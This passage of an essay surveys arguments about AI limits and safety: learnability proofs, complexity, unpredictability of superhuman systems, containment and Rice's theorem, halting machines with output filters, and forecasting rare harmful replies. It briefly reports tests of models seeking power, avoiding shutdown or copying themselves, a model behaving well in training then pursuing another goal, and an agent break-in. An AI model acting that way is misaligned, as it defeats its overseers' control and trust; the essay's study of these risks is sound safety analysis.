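Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. That margin may shrink as the situations get more complicated, though not exponentially fast. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies to a question are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeded 1.1% of the time might be good enough. The engineer's method doesn't have to produce such a program every time.

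This is a very low standard, so a proof that no practical method can meet it would be remarkable. The proof is a reduction from another problem, which computer scientists call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can always work out y from x, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The reduction works roughly like this:

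1. Suppose the engineer has a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give it the pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs.
4. If it beats a coin toss, a short program for predicting y exists. If it keeps failing, there is none.

The engineer could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. As with factoring, nobody has proved that fast methods don't exist, but most experts doubt that they do.

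Guerzhoy objects to step 2. The engineer's method works on human behaviour, whereas the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method might learn how people behave but fail completely on these pairs, so it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof succeeds only if the method must work on every such pattern. In that case, the proof shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

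He tests this by checking whether the argument proves too much. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so we could replace that behaviour with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The proof would then show that no practical method can learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

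Guerzhoy finds a possible defence in the paper and in a post by van Rooij, which is that the theorem covers only patterns that a computer can generate quickly. He replies that these still include a great many patterns that have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn despite this structure.

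Another way to repair the argument is to find some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt messages with a one-time pad, and no machine could learn to predict the ciphertext without the key. Guerzhoy accepts this but doesn't find it an interesting limit on AI, since other people can't predict the ciphertext either.

The choice of learning method matters too. Networks designed for images learn from photographs far more easily than a method with no built-in assumptions would. A short account of the theorem on the Dutch language and literature website Neerlandistiek (2024) includes this condition, describing the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

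Van Rooij and colleagues say that they gave their imaginary engineer ideal conditions, so real engineers must face a task at least as hard. Guerzhoy accepts that they made her task easier in some ways, but they may have made it harder in another by allowing any pattern. He claims that the theorem leaves open how hard human behaviour is to learn, not that it is easy. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the larger conclusion in an abstract on MathPsych, a website for mathematical psychologists, that any AI systems made in the short run are "at best decoys", though they may be.

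### Exact answers and good ones

Even an intractable problem may limit a machine very little. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, responds to the argument that most important tasks get harder so quickly as they grow that the best machine could handle only slightly larger ones than people can. According to that argument, the machine would gain only slightly more than people do, and the world would not change much.

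Gwern doubts nearly every step of the argument. The first mistake is to assume that an agent needs exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 25 cities there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about ten million years. The next table compares this with results from better methods.

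| Method | Number of cities | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every trip | 25 | The shortest trip, after ten million years |
| Best exact methods | 85,900 | The shortest trip |
| Approximate methods, by 2007 | 1,904,711 | A trip at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest |

The approximate trip adds less than 5 km for every 10,000 km of the shortest trip. (Mathematicians can show this without finding the shortest trip, by proving that no trip is shorter than a certain length.) A delivery company would hardly notice the difference, so it can learn almost nothing about its fuel bill from the theorem about exact solutions.

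A program can also get around an intractable problem by specialising in the cases that come up in practice, or its owner can change the task. For example, warehouse robots see less well than people, but their owners can put markings on the floor. Perfect play in Go becomes intractable as the board grows, yet programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly.

The essay also discusses the writer Ramez Naam's calculation that, if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the machine could copy itself, which would give 100%. The more serious answer is that intelligence doesn't have to keep growing forever to matter. It could reach sharply diminishing returns and still stop well above the human level.

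Still, complexity is often a fair guide to difficulty. Gwern emphasises that faster hardware and better programs can make a large difference between two agents facing the same problem. How much they help depends on how quickly the computation required grows with the problem's size. A machine a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger if the computation grows with the square of the size, but only about 20 more items if it doubles with each added item. Gwern concedes that the growth in computation "will still kick in at some point".

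Approximate answers can also be useless, or just as hard to find as exact ones. A key with a few wrong bits won't decrypt a message in a well-designed cipher. If the distances between cities could be any numbers, instead of distances on a map, even guaranteeing a trip no more than twice the shortest length would be NP-hard. Anyone using complexity to argue that a machine can't do a task therefore has to check whether that particular task has a good approximation and whether the cases that matter are the hard ones.

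### What the systems of 2026 can test

Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Only a machine with general intelligence could refute this, and failed attempts to build one can't confirm it. But some of their supporting claims are easier to test.

One is about conversation. In a passage Rapaport quotes, the book says nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments held persuasive conversations with thousands of strangers. Those conversations were short, and the systems were told what to argue for, so the experiments don't cover "any given conversation". But they still make the book's claim look much less plausible than it did in 2022.

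In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith cite two findings by OpenAI as reasons to distrust high test scores. Leading systems had scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI then examined 138 of the problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several systems could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Both findings are fair reasons to doubt the scores, but memorised solutions make a system look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse.

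They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit memorisation, on which leading systems scored only about 23% when it came out in 2025. They acknowledge that its problems are harder, so the lower score doesn't measure memorisation alone. The score is also weak evidence of how later systems perform.

They make a clearer prediction about tests with constantly renewed material. They expect machines to fail these tests because they think machines can't cope with sequences of words missing from their training data. Forecasting competitions are tests of this kind. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 by answering questions about events that had not happened when it was built, so it can't have memorised the answers. It coped with new material and beat people who faced the same difficulty. Questions about the next few months may still resemble earlier ones, though, and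 a longer or stranger change in the world would be a harder test.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is harder to test in this way, because it describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, and no finite list of successes can refute that. Guerzhoy's objection doesn't depend on how good AI systems are either, since it concerns a gap in the proof. The fluency of today's chatbots does suggest that much human writing follows patterns that machines can learn.

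The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out by agents, is evidence about line 6. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that those agents had general intelligence without contradicting themselves, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the break-in.

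## What people can predict about a machine that outperforms them

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, who argue from what machines can't predict, other writers argue from what people can't predict about machines. In brief, they argue that showing a machine to be safe requires predicting what it will do, that nobody can predict what a machine more intelligent than people will do, and that nobody can therefore show such a machine to be safe. Chess is a good first example because chess players have for decades faced machines that outperform them.

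### Knowing who will win

To work out everything a highly intelligent character would think of, an author would have to be as clever as the character. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. In his account, quoted on the *Vingean uncertainty* page of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, he tried something similar and an editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

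The same is true of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If one of its programmers could have predicted all its moves in her head, she could have played as well as it did by making those moves herself. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the former reference site Arbital, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no machine can play better than a person who already knows the best moves.

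A spectator who can't predict a player's moves can still predict other things, such as who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and his guess for either player's next move would be whatever looked best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win, and a loss would prove him wrong.

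His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they start. To make that prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads. The prediction works because the driver uses feedback and will take another route to the airport if roadworks close a street.

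A comparison on the LessWrong page shows how little a forecast of the winner depends on predicting the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator gives each a 5% chance. Her forecast of the move is calibrated but almost useless. Suppose a second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using her probabilities. She gives the same probabilities for both players' moves, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, she suspects that she has missed a good idea, but if RandomBlue makes one, she expects the game to end sooner.

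To predict an outcome from a machine's skill, we have to know what the machine is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to evaluate chess positions. People who don't know a machine's goal can predict from its skill only that it will probably achieve that goal, whatever it is, and this prediction isn't reassuring if the machine is working against them.

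Knowing a machine's means can help people predict what it will do even when they are uncertain of its goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't upset the board. She knows this because the program has no arm. An owner can limit a trading program's means in a similar way. It may choose shares so well that she can't foresee its orders, but if its account holds £10,000 and can't borrow, she can't lose more than that.

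### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's observation into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a machine that outperforms them will take, even if they know its final goals. "Precisely" means naming the action, not just the kind of action, and "consistently" means doing so every time. A weaker player might predict 39 of a champion's 40 moves and still lose the game by getting the other one wrong. Yampolskiy says his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that beat chance.

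The second step also has a gap, because someone can predict a machine's move without being any good at chess. A reader commenting on Arbital's page asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle we could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. With a second computer running the same program, that person could have the answer almost at once. Arbital's version of the principle excludes help from machines, and the proof needs the same condition.

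A copy of a machine can predict the machine's decision only if it receives the same information and makes the same random choices. These conditions are easy to meet in chess, where the position contains nearly everything that matters, but much harder to meet for a machine that reads the news or talks to strangers.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such theorems and notes how well each has been established. The next table gives some of its assessments.

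| Claimed limit | Proved, according to the survey? |
| --- | --- |
| Rice's theorem (explained below) | Yes |
| Nobody can contain a superintelligence | Yes |
| Nobody can predict a superhuman AI | Not rigorously, with the note "definition of superhuman?" |
| Nobody can control AI | Not rigorously, and "under degenerate conditions" |
| Nobody can always interrupt an AI | No, only under limited assumptions |

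Yampolskiy co-wrote the survey, so the doubt about his theorem is partly his own. The survey groups the theorems by what causes the limit and puts his among the limits on induction, which is learning general rules from limited experience. It also concludes that the limits on deduction, such as Turing's, rule out "100%-guarantees for security".

In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy similarly concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. His proof is consistent with the second claim, but the first would follow only if safety required predicting each action. The trading account shows that it doesn't always, since the owner has a firm guarantee about her losses even though she can't predict what the program will buy. It is harder to say whether anyone could put a comparable limit on a machine that can affect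 the world in many ways, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't address that question.

### A checker for harmful programs

A stronger argument comes from computer science. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine a checker that reads any program, together with its input, and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. They prove by reduction that no such checker can exist:

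1. Take any program M. It runs in isolation, so M itself does no harm.
2. Write a new program that first runs M and, if M ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker about the new program, which does harm if M halts and does none if M runs forever.
4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether M halts. Since this works for every M, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

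For example, M could search the even numbers above 2 in order for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. A perfect harm checker would have to determine whether he was right from a few lines of code.

Extending the limits on predicting programs in general to superintelligence requires extra assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. Because no one can always tell whether the machine would do harm, they conclude that total containment is impossible.

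The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It drew a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

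CSER also disputes the extra assumption, because engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, even if it is able to. Turing noted that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber could carry out any program by hand. People still choose what to work out for reasons that others can often understand.

### Rice's theorem

The proof doesn't depend on the meaning of harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same method works for any non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Suppose we want to know whether a program ever prints the letter X. We write a program that silently runs M and then prints X. It prints X if and only if M halts, so a perfect detector of X-printing programs would again solve Turing's problem.

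The theorem is about a program's results, and not about its text or how long it takes to run.

| Question | Does Rice's theorem rule out a perfect general method? |
| --- | --- |
| Does the program ever print the letter X? | Yes |
| Does it always give the same results as another program? | Yes |
| Is its code shorter than 1,000 lines? | No, anyone can count them |
| Does it stop within a million steps on this input? | No, anyone can run it for a million steps |

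If a system can carry out any computation, some questions about what it would do are undecidable, but those may not be the questions its users need answered. An ordinary laptop can carry out any computation that fits in its memory, and most people can predict what theirs will do when they open a document. People still move too quickly from undecidability to claims about how machines will behave. For instance, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any powerful enough AI will display "irreducible and unpredictable behavior".

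### What a checker can still do

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". No method can always be right, settle every case and finish in a reasonable time all at once, but a method that gives up one of these properties may still be useful.

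A cautious checker does not have to settle every case. It approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and otherwise answers "harmful" or "unknown". People then run only the programs it approves.

| Program | Does it do harm? | Cautious checker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prints a message and stops | No | Approved |
| Counts to a million, then does harm | Yes | Harmful |
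| Searches for a counterexample to Goldbach, then does harm | Only if Goldbach was wrong | Unknown |

Turing's proof implies that such a checker must sometimes refuse a harmless program, but not that it must ever approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that an approximate solution could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. A cautious checker makes all its errors by refusing harmless programs. It therefore fails their definition of containment, which requires letting every harmless program run, but it never approves a harmful one. It becomes less useful as it refuses more harmless programs, and a checker that refused everything would be perfectly safe but have no use.

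Engineers can write programs that are easy to check, and formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, has long worked this way. Alfonseca and colleagues say its methods cover only highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and can't help with machines that take the state of the world as their input. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but not a proven limit. CSER points out that researchers have proved the correctness of an operating system. An operating system runs programs its developers have never seen, and they can prove that none of those programs can write to another's memory without predicting what any of them will do.

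A time limit also blocks the reduction. Knowing whether a program does harm in its first million steps doesn't tell us whether M ever halts, because M might stop at step 1,000,001. Real computers are limited in a similar way, since a machine with N bits of memory has only 2<sup>N</sup> possible states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. Checking is still impractical, because even with a million bits, the number of states has about 300,000 digits. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no single method works for finite computers of every size, which follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a counterpart of Turing's result for finite structures.

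All these methods assume a definition of harm. People can prove that a program never writes to the wrong part of memory because "the wrong part of memory" has an exact meaning. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harming people, and undecidability is not the reason. A proof also covers only what it describes, so a proof that assumes working hardware gives no protection against hardware faults. For machines that act in the world, finding the right definition and description may be harder than finding the proof.

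### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid undecidability by design. They start from a few operations that are certain to finish and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. This gives infinitely many machines, all of which halt. They assume that someone has written a judge function, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input.

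The most common kind of neural network meets the halting condition because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and someone could run the network on each one and ask the judge about the result. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable. The next table shows how long this check would take at a billion inputs a second.

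| Bits of input | Possible inputs | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 million | A thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days |
| 80 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 38 million years |
| 784 (a black-and-white picture of 28 × 28 dots) | 10<sup>236</sup> | Far longer than the age of the universe |

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is intractable. Many networks follow a linear formula within each of many regions of possible inputs, so someone could shorten the check by testing regions instead of single inputs.

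Their more practical proposal is a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and if it rejects the output, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead. This works for any network that halts, including trained ones, and nobody has to understand the network. A filter can fully enforce a simple requirement. For example, if a network should give a probability, a final step can force every output to lie between 0 and 1.

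The most important requirement here is that the filter block harmful answers, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises all of them. Companies train classifiers for this purpose, but a trained classifier is another neural network that can make mistakes. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also miss harm that comes from several together, just as two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination.

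Halting is also harder to guarantee for an agent than for a single network. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and might never produce the signal to stop, so companies cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent adds another loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. That loop may never end, in which case the halting problem returns. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

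They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees that the system eventually halts. But it does so only if the system really pursues U, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers gave it is the very thing they set out to verify. A counter doesn't depend on the system's goals, so it is the safer choice.

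A machine can do a lot of damage before it halts. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system behaves acceptably, but does not make it do so. Their title implies more than that. For large trained networks, proving that they halt removes a theoretical obstacle to checking their behavior, but leaves a practical one that is almost as bad.

### Forecasting rare failures

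Even if nobody can check every input, we can measure how often a system fails, but simple testing reveals little about rare failures. If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a harmful reply, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.3%. A popular model answers billions of prompts a day, and a 0.3% failure rate would mean three million harmful replies per billion prompts.

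Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. Most of them work at the AI company Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts that the model refused can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest probabilities follow a pattern.

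In the pattern they assume, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

where C and k are positive numbers that the test has to supply. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test.
2. Take the ten highest and find the C and k that fit them best.
3. Use the formula to calculate Q(n) for a much larger number of prompts.

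The next table is an invented example in which each tenfold increase in n halves −log Q(n).

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | How we know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured in the test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured in the test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer may see only refusals in a test of 1,000 prompts even though, according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 similar prompts would probably succeed one time in ten. The refusals therefore don't show that the model is safe.

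Small risks can also add up even when no single prompt is bad. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the test results, whereas the method uses only the ten highest. The next table gives the average errors as factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

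| What they forecast | Error using the ten highest | Error using all the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a given elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, although a few very bad forecasts contribute a lot to it. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. Being too optimistic is the more dangerous error in a safety test, and the method made it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative.

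Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such replies in more than half of its attempts.

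The researchers also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered two-option questions after instructions that gave it various jobs and personalities. When none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of its highest probability of choosing that option was off by an average of 14 percentage points. But the researchers point out that a model's answers to two-option questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

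These are statistical predictions, so none of the theorems in this section rules them out. They don't identify which prompt will succeed or what the model will output. Their main weakness is how far they must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as in the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue that far but lacked the resources to check. The ten highest results also depend partly on luck, and a small test may contain no highly unusual prompts.

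### When the model or its situation changes

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. They say this assumption may fail because attackers adapt to the model and customers find new uses for it. A small change in the prompts can matter more than all the errors in the table. Suppose a model fails on one in a million familiar prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is later of a new kind, on which the model fails one time in ten, the overall failure rate rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. No analysis of the old prompts could have revealed this increase.

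A machine may also behave differently in use because it has learned the wrong goal. Melo and colleagues describe the worry that a large model could do what its designers want throughout training and then pursue another objective once deployed, which they call theoretically possible. The forecast would then fail just as the passenger's forecast about the airport would if his friend had always meant to go somewhere else. As long as both destinations lay in the same direction, the turns along the way would not have shown which one the friend had in mind.

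Companies also replace their models every few months, and a failure rate measured on one version is only a rough guide to the next. Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility argument to whether a certified property survives when a system modifies itself. For a particular system, someone could still try to prove that every permitted change preserves the property. Without such a proof, people have to test the system again after each change, and they can do that only if they control when it changes.

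Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can see a model getting closer to a failure and update the forecast. As in pinball, this feedback helps because nobody has to forecast further ahead than the next correction. But the measurements come too late if the risk grows too quickly for people to notice and respond, or if the first failure would be catastrophic.
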